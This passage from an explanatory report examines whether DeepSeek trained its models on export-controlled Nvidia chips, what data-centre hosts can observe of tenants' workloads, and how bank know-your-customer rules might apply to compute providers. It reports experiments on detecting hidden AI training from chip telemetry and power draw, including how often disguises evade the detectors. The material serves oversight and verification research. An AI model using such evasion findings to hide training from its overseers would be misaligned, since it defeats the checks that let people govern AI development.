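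The agreements with Apex describe it as a customer buying computing power, but filings in Malaysia show that it was also a secured creditor, because Speedmatrix had pledged its IT equipment and intellectual property to Apex. If Speedmatrix defaulted, Apex could try to claim the servers. A customer that has paid billions in advance has a commercial reason to want this protection, and a pledge does not make it the owner. But the pledge gave a Chinese group's subsidiary a claim on machines that it probably could not have bought under the headquarters test. Aolani, ByteDance's supplier in Malaysia, said that its customers had no such claims.

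In 2024 Megaspeed listed a company called MSFusion as a wholly owned subsidiary, but by 2026 the Malaysian register showed WFCT Cayman Holdings as MSFusion's only shareholder. A customer or landlord could easily have missed the change. BIS put MSFusion on the Entity List by name. If BIS had relied on the suspended 50% rule instead, it would have needed to know who owned the Cayman company, which the Malaysian filing does not show.

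Apex's collateral gives investigators a better reason to look to Alibaba than the name on the service agreements does, because it ties Apex's money to particular equipment. However, it does not identify the engineers who used the servers. The deposits and the pledge would also look the same whether Apex reserved the machines to train a new model, to run existing models for Alibaba's customers, or for both.

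## From chips to a model: the dispute over DeepSeek's Nvidia hardware

DeepSeek, an AI developer in Hangzhou that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, publishes its models under its own name and lets anyone download the weights, so nobody disputes who sponsored them. But since January 2025, analysts, members of Congress and US officials have claimed that DeepSeek had more Nvidia chips than it admitted, or better ones, and that it obtained some of them illegally.

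The dispute involves four questions: which chips DeepSeek had, how it got them, whether that was lawful at the time, and which chips trained which model. An answer to one does not necessarily answer another, though people often treat it as if it did. A company can own 50,000 chips and train a model on 2,000 of them, or it can train on rented chips.

### What DeepSeek has published

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a number the company repeated in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with the same arithmetic speed but slower connections between chips. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours, including 2.664 million for pre-training, the main phase. At an assumed rent of two dollars per chip-hour, the whole run comes to $5.576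 million.

The training cost that DeepSeek reported for V3 is a notional rent for a cluster the company calls its own, so it doesn't show what DeepSeek spent on chips, buildings or staff. According to DeepSeek's report, it also excludes earlier research and test runs on designs, algorithms and data. Many people still read it as the price of building V3 from scratch.

In September 2025 DeepSeek published figures in *Nature* for R1, a reasoning model built on V3. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* gives the cost and a cluster of 512 H800s. TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* gives a training time of 80 hours, which would cost only about $82,000 at two dollars per chip-hour. *China's AI Model Lands on Nature Cover!* adds 198 hours for R1-Zero, an experimental predecessor. At that rate the two runs together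 cost about $285,000, nearly all of the reported $294,000.

Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* points out that the $294,000 comes on top of the roughly $6 million for the base model. The accounting is slightly circular, because V3's final training stage used a model from the R1 series as a teacher. V3's 5,000 chip-hours for that stage do not seem to include the chip-hours used to train the teacher.

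The *Nature* supplement also mentions A100s, which DeepSeek used for early experiments with smaller models. DeepSeek's engineers had already described a cluster of 10,000 A100s in a 2024 paper, although TechSpot calls the supplement the company's first acknowledgement that it owned any.

### Do the numbers for V3 fit together?

An outsider can estimate how much arithmetic a training run needs. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token, a token being a word or a piece of one. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only part of the network. In V3 that part has 37 billion parameters. DeepSeek says it pre-trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives:

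6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training are about 9.6 billion chip-seconds, so each chip would have averaged 340 trillion operations per second. The H100's TPP of 15,832 implies a peak of 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and the H800 is about as fast. DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic in 8 bits, so its chips ran at roughly 17% of their peak, or 35% of the 16-bit peak. Both figures are believable, since chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from one another.

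Two outside estimates come close to DeepSeek's numbers. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used its own formulas to predict 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations and about 2.5 million chip-hours. *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, a November 2026 report by the US research group Unemployment Labs, estimated that the run needed 2,000 to 2,500 chips.

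V3's low chip-hour total can be explained without a hidden stock of chips. Much of the early disbelief came from comparing V3 with American models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million H100 chip-hours, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), or 11 times as many as V3. But Llama also needed about 11 times as many operations, because it uses all 405 billion parameters for every token and trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens.

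The match shows that DeepSeek's figure isn't impossibly low. Even at the full 8-bit peak, pre-training would have taken about 460,000 chip-hours, so any figure below that would have been false. However, anyone who knows the rule of thumb could invent a number that fits. Outsiders can count V3's parameters in the published weights, but they must rely on DeepSeek for the number of tokens, and twice as many tokens would have needed twice as much computing. The check also doesn't cover abandoned runs, and it would give the same result if DeepSeek had used H100s instead of H800s, or a cluster in Malaysia instead of China.

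The better evidence for H800s is in V3's engineering. The technical report lists the speed of the links between chips in a server as 160 gigabytes per second, far less than an H100 offers. DeepSeek's engineers designed their software around these slow links and reserved 20 processor cores on each chip for moving data. A team that mainly used H100s would have had less reason to do this work. Still, software written for H800s also runs on H100s, so the design doesn't prove which chips DeepSeek used for the final run.

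### How many chips DeepSeek had

SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips. The estimate included roughly 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and most of the rest were H20s, a weaker chip made for China. SemiAnalysis did not provide purchase records that an outsider could check.

Even if SemiAnalysis was right about the 50,000 chips, DeepSeek could have trained V3 on 2,048 of them, or about 4%, as it said. The rest could have been used for experiments, for answering users' questions or for the hedge fund's work. The larger stock would cast doubt on a different claim, that DeepSeek could compete with very little hardware.

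In April 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that DeepSeek used tens of thousands of chips that were then under export restrictions. The committee seems to have relied largely on SemiAnalysis for the number, so its report adds little independent evidence. The report's wording also covers H800s and H20s that DeepSeek could have bought before they were restricted. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money was not the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". This suggests the company wanted more chips than it had, which is compatible with either count.

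### Whether the purchases were lawful

The answer depends on the chip and the date, because the United States tightened its rules several times.

| Chip | When Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence | Connection to DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | Until 2022 | Early experiments, by DeepSeek's own account |
| H100 | Practically never, since the controls arrived as it went on sale | Claimed by SemiAnalysis and a US official |
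| H800 | Until October 2023 | V3 and R1, by DeepSeek's own account |
| H20 | Until April 2025 | Claimed by SemiAnalysis |
| Blackwell chips (B200, B300, GB200, GB300) | Never | Claimed for V4 |

Nvidia says it delivered the H800s used to train R1 before the restrictions took effect, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. If the same is true of the chips used to train V3, DeepSeek could lawfully use them in 2024, because a later ban on sales does not make an earlier delivery illegal. Nvidia has records of its own sales, but as the seller it has an interest in those sales having been legal.

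The 10,000 H100s are the difficult part of SemiAnalysis's estimate, because under the headquarters test a supplier would have needed a licence to sell them to DeepSeek in any country. DeepSeek could still have rented them abroad, which was lawful on the usual reading of the rules at the time. SemiAnalysis wrote that DeepSeek had "access to" the chips, which could mean that it bought them or rented them.

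### The alleged routes

Singapore attracted suspicion first, because Nvidia attributed about a fifth of its sales to customers there. The Singapore government said in early 2025 that most of these sales were only billed to Singapore, and that deliveries there made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue. It also cited Nvidia's assurance that there was no reason to believe DeepSeek had obtained controlled products from Singapore. News reports linked DeepSeek to the servers in Singapore's fraud case, but the charges against the three men concern what they told the suppliers.

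In June 2025 an unnamed senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had large volumes of H100s. The official said DeepSeek had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade export controls and was seeking remote access to data centres there, but declined to say whether it had succeeded. Nvidia responded that its own review indicated DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s. The official named no shell company, so reporters could not search company registers as they had for Skycom and Megaspeed.

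In December 2025 The Information, citing six unnamed people, reported that DeepSeek was training its next model on thousands of Nvidia Blackwell chips. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* relays the alleged smuggling method. Data centres in Southeast Asia received the servers legally, and Nvidia or its partners installed and tested them. Dealers then took the servers apart, got them through customs under false pretences and reassembled them in China. They reportedly preferred eight-chip servers because these were easier to move.

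Nvidia said it had received no tips about or evidence of "phantom data centres" (Geo News, *Is China's DeepSeek using Nvidia's banned Blackwell AI chips?*) and that such smuggling "seems far-fetched" (China Money Network, *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips*, 2026). The technique looks more plausible since prosecutors described the dummy servers in the Super Micro case, but nothing in that indictment ties DeepSeek to the scheme.

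On 23 February 2026 an unnamed senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical traces of American chips, but would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek got the chips. The Telegraph India's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* carries the report and the replies. Nvidia declined to comment, and neither DeepSeek nor the Commerce Department responded. China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the circumstances, and the embassy in Washington objected to "expansive use of export controls".

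The location is the most important part of the February claim. Blackwells in Inner Mongolia would have needed an export licence, and none is known. DeepSeek could probably have lawfully used the same chips in a rented Malaysian data hall at the time. The official and The Information's sources both placed the chips inside China, but neither account included a serial number, invoice or photograph that the public could examine.

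### Traces of Blackwell in V4

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 in two versions, Flash and Pro. Reports had long connected the company with Huawei's Ascend chips as well as Nvidia's. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed*, an analysis of popular models as of May 2026, found that DeepSeek had not disclosed any training on Ascend in its model cards or technical reports.

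Unemployment Labs looked for an answer in the model's weights. Before training starts, software fills a model with random-looking numbers, which a generator produces from a starting number called a seed. The same seed always gives the same sequence. On an Nvidia chip, many parallel workers share the job, and the number of workers depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has. In a simplified example from Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, one of 48 workers fills positions 1, 49 and 97, but with 40 workers the same numbers land in positions 1, 41 and 81.

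Training changes most of the numbers but leaves some unchanged, such as those reserved for symbols that never occur in the training data. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads Unemployment Labs, searched about six trillion combinations of seed and layout for ones that would reproduce these unchanged numbers. V4-Flash matched a chip with 148 cores, like the B200 and B300, and V4-Pro matched one with 152, like the GB200 and GB300. V3 matched the Hopper generation.

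The physical test of V4-Flash is probably the strongest part of the work. DePue found the same seed in V3 and V4-Flash and ran the ordinary software on real chips. A B300 exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of V4-Flash's weights, and an H100 reproduced V3's preserved values. Neither chip could reproduce the other model's rows, and changing the seed by one eliminated the match. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

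H800s, H100s and H200s leave the same fingerprint, so in the older dispute over H100s, V3's weights are compatible with both DeepSeek's account and the State Department official's.

For V4, the fingerprint identifies the chip that created the model's starting values. Developers normally create these values on the cluster that then trains the model, but DeepSeek could have created them on one Blackwell server and trained the model on other chips. Unemployment Labs says its evidence supports but does not prove the inference that Blackwells did the training. An AMD chip with about half its processing units switched off can produce the same layouts. DePue ruled this out for V4-Flash and considers it very unlikely for V4-Pro. That AMD chip is also under export controls, so this explanation would hardly help DeepSeek.

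The estimates of cluster size are much weaker. Unemployment Labs estimates that V4-Pro was trained on 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells, but its full range is 750 to 6,000, and it assumes that the chips that created the model's starting values also did the training. Barik's *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips to train its most advanced AI* reports about 12,000 chips in total for five Chinese training runs, while the best estimates in the report's current version add up to between 6,600 and 9,250.

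Outside checks of the method were also incomplete in mid-November 2026. DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic verified the results, but he does not name them. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* reports that the public code lacked the data for V4-Pro and that no outside group had repeated all the tests on physical chips. Anyone with the weights and access to the right chips can try to repeat them, but outsiders cannot check the claims of unnamed officials in this way.

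The two V4 fingerprints may hint at where the chips were. B200s and B300s commonly come in the eight-chip servers that smugglers reportedly prefer. GB200s and GB300s usually come in racks of 72 chips, which are harder to dismantle and hide, so a rented cluster abroad seems a somewhat more likely explanation for V4-Pro. The inference is weak, because a bank filing of November 2026 placed a GB300 rack in Shanghai.

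Unemployment Labs doesn't claim to know where the chips were, how DeepSeek got access to them or whether anyone broke the law. Fernholz, in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models*, points out that they could have been in an offshore data centre. The US rule of November 2026 came seven months after V4's release. Licensed H200s can't explain the result, because they are Hopper chips. They also came too late for V4, since China first allowed their sale in the quarter that ended in July 2026, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants despite Pentagon*.

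No US agency is known to have published the evidence behind the official's February claim or a finding that DeepSeek violated export controls. The Vanguard, in *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, found no comment from DeepSeek or the other developers on the fingerprints.

### The records that would settle it

| Question | What the public claims rest on | Record that would settle it |
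|---|---|---|
| Which chips did DeepSeek have? | Its own papers for A100s and H800s; an analyst's estimate and an unnamed official for H100s; unnamed sources for a stock of Blackwells | A dated inventory with serial numbers, checked against the machines and Nvidia's sales records |
| How did it get them? | Nvidia's statements for H800s; unnamed sources for shell companies and smuggling | Invoices, shipping papers and payments for those serial numbers, or the rental contracts |
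| Was that lawful at the time? | Published rules, applied to disputed facts | Delivery dates and places, BIS licence files and proof of who the real customer was |
| Which chips trained which model? | DeepSeek's papers for V3 and R1; public weights for V4's starting values | Job logs that connect chip serial numbers to successive checkpoints |

Nvidia's records could probably settle most of the argument about H800s, because those were ordinary sales to China. They would be less useful for tracing a smuggled server sold under a false customer's name. For V4, the landlord's and cloud operator's files would show a rental if there was one, but the absence of such files would not prove smuggling.

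DeepSeek could settle the last question for V3 without disclosing its whole chip inventory by letting an auditor compare the logs and saved checkpoints with the machines in the cluster. If it had made cryptographic training records during the run, the logs would be harder to forge afterwards. No public rule requires DeepSeek to show any of this to American investigators. An audit that confirmed 2,048 H800s for V3 would also not show where V4's chips came from.

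## What data-centre landlords and cloud operators can see of a tenant's work

If DeepSeek trained V4 on rented chips abroad, the companies that housed and operated those chips probably have records of the job. Each company's records depend on which parts of the installation it controls. A landlord that rents out floor space has little more than a power meter and a door log. A company that runs the training job for its customer can see almost everything, though it may still not know whom the customer is working for.

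### Who controls the equipment

Besides colocation and bare-metal rental, hosts offer two arrangements in which they do more of the work. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that the operator's software runs on a physical server. The customer installs an operating system inside it, while the operator's own system runs underneath. In a managed training service, the customer supplies data and a training program, or only data and some settings, and the operator runs the job.

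Contracts vary, but control usually looks like this:

| Arrangement | Building | Network switches | Management processor | Operating system | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colocation | Landlord | Tenant | Tenant | Tenant | Tenant |
| Bare-metal rental | Operator or its landlord | Operator | Operator | Tenant | Tenant for disks inside the servers, operator for shared storage |
| Virtual machine | Operator or its landlord | Operator | Operator | Operator underneath, tenant inside | Operator |
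| Managed training | Operator or its landlord | Operator | Operator | Operator | Operator |

The management processor is a small separate computer on a server's main board. It works even when the rest of the server is off. Whoever controls it can restart the server, reinstall its software and read its temperature and power sensors.

In the invented chain, Elm is a colocation landlord. It measures Dogwood's power use for billing, often averaged over about 15 minutes, and it knows who entered the hall and how many racks arrived. It could install a meter that takes readings more often on Dogwood's supply without touching a server. It can't read the chips' usage counters, because the servers and switches belong to Dogwood and a lease normally forbids the landlord from connecting anything to them. YTL described a similarly limited role in its statement on Megaspeed.

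Dogwood rents out bare-metal servers, so it can see more. It can count the data passing through each switch port and read each server's power draw through the management processor. The chips' detailed usage counters are harder to read, because the readings pass through software that Alder's engineers control. Many operators ask tenants to install a monitoring program that detects broken chips, but a tenant with full control of the server can remove the program or feed it false readings.

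With virtual machines, the operator can also measure processor time and disk activity from the host machine. However, operators often connect the AI chips directly to the virtual machine to avoid losing speed, and the tenant then controls the usage counters again. In a managed service, the operator's software starts the job, so its logs list the chips, the error rates and the checkpoints. Aolani, ByteDance's supplier in Malaysia, moved towards this kind of service in July 2026. *Aolani & Rafay deploy NVIDIA DSX OS on GB200 NVL72* (Mitchell, 2026) relays the companies' claim that Aolani's new platform gives operators oversight of usage, security policies and system health. The announcement does not show whether ByteDance's servers are on the platform.

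Contracts and laws limit what operators may do with this access. A cloud contract usually lets the operator use measurements for billing, maintenance and security, but bars it from opening the customer's files without permission or a legal order. In the European Union, data-protection law covers login names and network addresses that point to a particular person, so an operator needs a legal ground for keeping them. Power readings from a hall full of servers seldom reveal anything about an individual, so privacy law restricts their use less.

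Encryption hides the content of most data that enters or leaves a data centre, but not its volume, its timing or the address at the other end. Traffic between the servers is often unencrypted, but there is far too much of it to store, so hosts count it without copying it. If each of Alder's 2,048 chips used a 400-gigabit connection fully, a complete recording would grow by about 100 terabytes per second.

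### How training differs from serving a model

In training, each chip processes a share of the data, then the chips exchange results, update the weights and repeat the cycle hundreds of thousands of times. They all have to wait for the slowest, so thousands of chips do the same thing at nearly the same moment. Serving a model to users is less regular because requests arrive at different times. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) describes chips that shift rapidly between reading a prompt, generating an answer at lower power, and idling.

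This difference shows up in the power draw. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) models training as alternating between high and low power about once a second. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that an H100's power falls by about 80% within milliseconds when it pauses calculation to communicate with other chips. When thousands of chips serve users, their individual fluctuations mostly cancel out, and their total power draw varies with the time of day.

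A landlord needs a fast meter to notice the one-second rhythm, and ordinary equipment may be too slow. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-megawatt Meta site where the racks' power supplies report averages over a full second. Meta's engineers also removed the pulses altogether, using software that fills the pauses with dummy calculations. These can draw nearly 800 watts per chip, and the software slows training by less than 3%. Meta did this because the swings can damage power equipment and destabilise the grid, so a tenant with a smooth power curve isn't necessarily hiding anything.

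The chip utilisation counter that operators usually watch measures the share of time a chip was doing anything at all, not how much arithmetic it did. During training it stays high for days on every chip at once, but high utilisation alone does not show that a tenant is training a model, because a busy chatbot can keep its chips occupied too.

Traffic between servers is a better clue to whether a tenant is training a model or running a finished one. Each chip in Meta's cluster has an 800-gigabit connection to a network reserved for exchanges between servers, and a 200-gigabit connection for everything else. During training, all the servers send similar amounts of data over the reserved network in the same rhythm. A model in service usually runs as many separate copies, each on a small group of chips, so most of its traffic stays within those groups.

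Training a model and running a chatbot also differ in how data flows in and out. At about four bytes per token, the 14.8 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used for V3 would take up roughly 60 terabytes, and the finished weights less than one. A training tenant therefore brings in a lot of data early on and takes out a single large file at the end, whereas a chatbot exchanges small messages with thousands of addresses all day. If engineers carry the data in on hard drives, as they did in Malaysia, network counters won't record it, and only the visitor log might show evidence of the delivery.

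The length of a server reservation is weak evidence of whether a tenant is training a model. A tenant that reserves a block of neighbouring servers for three months may be planning a training run, since a public service needs servers for as long as it has users. But many customers sign for a year or more and use the same chips for both training and running a service.

Checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, can be stronger evidence of training. They contain the weights and the running averages that the software needs to resume training, so a checkpoint of a 500-billion-weight model can take up about seven terabytes. If the software saves one every hour or two, many servers send a burst of data to storage at regular intervals. An operator that provides the storage can see these bursts even if the tenant encrypts the files. A server that answers users, by contrast, loads the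 weights once and writes little afterwards.

Several kinds of work fall between training and serving:

- Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller set of data, generally with fewer chips and for a shorter time. In the simulations of Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, a training cycle takes 0.7 to 2 seconds and a fine-tuning cycle 1.4 to 3.3 seconds, so the two overlap.
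- In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a program scores them and the software adjusts the weights accordingly. Writing the answers often takes most of the time, and it looks like serving. Some developers do it on separate servers, whose host might never notice any training.
- Weather models and other scientific simulations also alternate between calculating and exchanging data, and they save checkpoints as well.
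- A finished model that works through millions of documents in large batches can have a regular rhythm that resembles training.

### Experiments on recognising training

In 2026 several groups tested whether software can use such signals to tell training from other work. The broadest experiment, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026), used only readings that Nvidia chips already provide. It recorded nine of them once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. The data came from 1,404 runs on nine types of chip and included training, serving, scientific computing, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work. False alarms at that rate would be a nuisance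 if a host acted on every half-minute reading, but a large run lasts for weeks, so the host can check it many times.

Rahman and Tajdari also tested 20 families of disguise that a tenant might use, over five rounds. New disguises often worked at first. Once the classifier had learned from other disguises, it recognised unfamiliar ones 95.2% of the time on average, but only 43% to 87% of the time when the evader had studied how the classifier worked. It caught at least 99.6% of the disguised jobs that ran on several chips. This is encouraging for hosts because a large run uses thousands of chips, but the biggest machines in the experiment had eight.

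These results depend on readings that the tenant can't falsify. The experiment assumes that the tenant does not control the host's operating system, which best matches a managed service. Tenants do control it in a bare-metal rental, and with virtual machines, whether the assumption holds depends on how the operator connects the chips. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) notes that current chips offer little telemetry that an outsider can trust, and tests whether delays in small timed tasks could reveal how busy a chip is.

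An external sensor avoids this problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier reached 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. Weight updates were the easiest to recognise, because power dips briefly during them. When training was disguised, the classifier caught at least 99% of cases for three of four unfamiliar disguises, but only 48% to 88% for the hardest one, which mixed small updates into ordinary serving work. Adding a rule to detect the power dip raised this to 98% or more. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, which would substantially raise the bill for a sponsor that pays by the hour.

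A host can also check whether a tenant's work departs from what it declared, without knowing in advance what hidden training looks like. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current drawn by an H200 GPU while it was idle or serving a small model, and then flagged anything different. The method caught at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including disguised training, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. It depends on a clean reference recording. When 18 windows of training got into a reference set of 340, the method no longer detected one kind of hidden training and gave no sign of the failure. The tenant would also have to declare its work and let someone record it, which an ordinary lease doesn't provide for.

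Both probe experiments measured one chip at close range, and a landlord has no right to open a tenant's servers and attach a probe. The landlord does control the electricity supply to the hall, where Kimpson and colleagues placed their simulated meter. Their method tracks the one-second rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. In five-minute samples, it detected at least 96% of undisguised runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second, so the one-second averages from Meta's power supplies would be too coarse.

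Of the eight disguises simulated, only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle often defeated the method. With a day of observation, the method still detected 87% of the runs that used the strongest form of this disguise. In a test with a very small model, the disguise nearly doubled the computing needed to reach the same result. But all the power data were synthetic, and the method detects a rhythm rather than training itself. Kimpson and colleagues also acknowledge that energy storage between the chips and the meter could flatten the rhythm, so the meter would then have to be closer to the chips.

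### Confidential computing

Confidential computing uses hardware encryption to hide a tenant's work from the operator of the machine. The main processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that never leaves the chip, so the operator's software can read only scrambled data from it. Recent AI chips, starting with the H100, can also block outside access to their own memory and encrypt the data they exchange with the virtual machine. These protections prevent the operator from copying the weights, the training data or the program.

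The operator can still measure how much power the servers draw, how much data they send and how long the tenant keeps them. It loses some more detailed signals because Nvidia switches off certain performance counters in this mode to prevent leaks. Honest developers have good reason to accept this, since the mode protects their weights from theft by the host's staff, but the same protection also benefits a sponsor that wants to stay hidden.

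Attestation restores some of the lost visibility. When the machine starts, the hardware calculates a digital fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key that the manufacturer placed in the chip. Anyone who receives the signed statement can verify the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compare the fingerprint with that of a known program. Tenants mainly use this to check that the operator has not tampered with the machine.

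Attestation could also help the host. If a tenant agreed to run a particular monitoring program, attestation could prove that the program was running unaltered, and the program could report how much computing a job had used without revealing the model. Heim and colleagues think that such services could, after further research, let customers prove detailed facts about their work while keeping the rest secret. Rahman and Tajdari say that trustworthy telemetry would need counters that the tenant can't alter, signed readings that it can't replay from an earlier job, and a verified monitoring program. Chips don't yet offer all of this, and even if they did, it would not identify the sponsor. An attestation identifies a chip and a program, and Alder could run an approved program under Birch's name as easily as under its own.

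### An 18-megawatt tenancy

Suppose Elm has another tenant, which rents 18 megawatts for its computers and uses nearly all of it. Elm knows nothing else about the equipment, but it can roughly convert power to chips using the figures for Meta's site. That site has about 83,000 GB200 chips on 150 megawatts, or 1.8 kilowatts per chip, including each chip's share of the network, storage and supporting servers. Ardestani and colleagues calculate that the same 150 megawatts would have supported 108,000 H100s, at 1.4 kilowatts each.

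To estimate the scale of training, Elm can assume that the chips run at about 35% of their peak 16-bit speed, the efficiency DeepSeek reported for its H800s when training V3. Ardestani and colleagues rate a GB200 at 2.4 times an H100's training performance.

| | If the chips are H100s | If the chips are GB200s |
|---|---|---|
| Chips on 18 megawatts | About 13,000 | About 10,000 |
| Racks of chips, as Meta builds them | About 810 | About 280 |
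| Operations in 90 days | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 6.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Compared with V3's pre-training | 11 times | 20 times |

Elm can tell which column applies by counting racks. It might also know that GB200s need liquid cooling. With GB200s, the tenant would need about 140 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. A US order in force from 2023 to January 2025 required developers to report a model at that level.

The estimate of the number of chips is fairly good, perhaps to within a third if the hall resembles Meta's. The estimate of the training scale is much less certain, because it assumes that the tenant is training a single model the whole time. A tenant using 18 megawatts could instead be running six jobs of the size that Alder runs, or a popular chatbot. A fast meter could help to distinguish these cases. If one job used all the chips and their power fell by 30% in each cycle, the tenancy's draw would drop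 by about five megawatts every second or so. In the simulations, Kimpson and colleagues' method detected a run even when it made up only a fifth of the computing load.

Even a perfect meter would measure energy rather than computation. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that one operation on an A100 can use between 0.8 and 19.5 trillionths of a joule, depending mostly on the precision of the numbers. A tenant can therefore do much more work than it declares with the energy that the declared work would need. In the worst case, a power reading could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of everything the chip could have done in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster format. This upper bound may overstate what a tenant could hide, but the researchers constructed a schedule that hid at least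 41%. When they let the verifier check much more than the power draw, the bound fell to about 6%.

### For whom the run takes place

Power use, network traffic and the bursts of data from saving checkpoints could together make Dogwood nearly certain that the servers billed to Cedar spent 90 days on one training job, but these signals would look the same whoever had ordered the job.

The size and date of a run can slightly narrow the list of possible sponsors. DeepSeek's published figures imply that V3's pre-training took about 54 days on 2,048 chips. A host whose tenant ran a job of that size shortly before a model's release would have reason to wonder whether the two were connected. But many developers rent clusters of that size, and a hidden sponsor need not publish accurate figures or release the model at all.

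Telemetry is more useful for checking a customer's claims. If Birch said it needed the servers for a customer-service chatbot, three months of synchronised training would contradict that. Dogwood would then have a good reason to ask Cedar whom it was serving.

Names are more likely to appear in the routine records of running a cluster. Chips fail regularly in a run of this size, and somebody has to report the faults, arrange replacements and log in to restart the job. If Alder's engineers do this themselves, they may leave names, e-mail addresses or network addresses in the host's support system, though a careful sponsor would avoid this by sending every request through Birch.

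A sponsor can also divide its work among several hosts. A single training run is hard to split because the chips must exchange data constantly, but early experiments, fine-tuning and generating answers for reinforcement learning can take place in different data centres under different tenants' names. Each host would see a moderate-sized job, and none could tell that the jobs belonged together unless the hosts compared records.

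## Know-your-customer rules for computing power before November 2026

Measurements of a tenant's machines do not reveal the sponsor, so a host has to ask its customer who is behind the job and then check the answer. Banks have had to do this for decades under know-your-customer (KYC) rules. From 2021 the US government tried several times to write similar rules for companies that rent out computing power, but it never finished them.

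### How banks check their customers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) lists the know-your-customer duties of American banks. If Birch opened an account, the bank would first ask for its name, address and registration papers and verify them, for instance against a company register. It would then identify the people who own or control Birch and judge how risky Birch is as a customer, checking more closely if the risk is high. Once the account was open, the bank would monitor its payments and report suspicious ones to FinCEN.

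Monitoring a customer's activity can reveal what the first check missed. HSBC accepted Huawei's account of Skycom in 2013 and learned more from Huawei's payments three years later.

Egan and Heim also write that the rules took years to work. US regulators did not enforce the reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports, but also to more evasion. Some customers split large transactions into several below the $10,000 reporting threshold, a practice called structuring that Congress later made a crime.

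### Correspondent accounts

A Malaysian bank without an American branch may keep a dollar account at a New York bank and use it for its customers' payments. The New York bank is called the correspondent and the Malaysian bank the respondent. The correspondent handles money for people it has never met, much as Dogwood runs jobs for Cedar's customers. If the respondent lets a third bank use the account, bankers call this nesting.

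The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standards. A correspondent must find out what business the respondent does, how well its home regulator supervises it and whether its checks on customers are adequate. The correspondent generally does not have to identify the respondent's customers. If those customers can use the account directly, as with a payable-through account, the correspondent must also satisfy itself that the respondent has checked them and can provide their details on request. American banks must also ask certain high-risk foreign banks whether they serve other foreign banks through the account.

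A payable-through account is the closest parallel to nested tenancy, because Alder's engineers log in to Dogwood's servers directly. Under the same duties, Dogwood would have to make sure that Cedar had investigated Birch and could produce the file, but it would not have to investigate Birch itself. The parallel is weaker in that a respondent bank has a licence and a regulator that inspects its customer files, whereas a reseller of computing power may have neither.

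### Two proposals for computing

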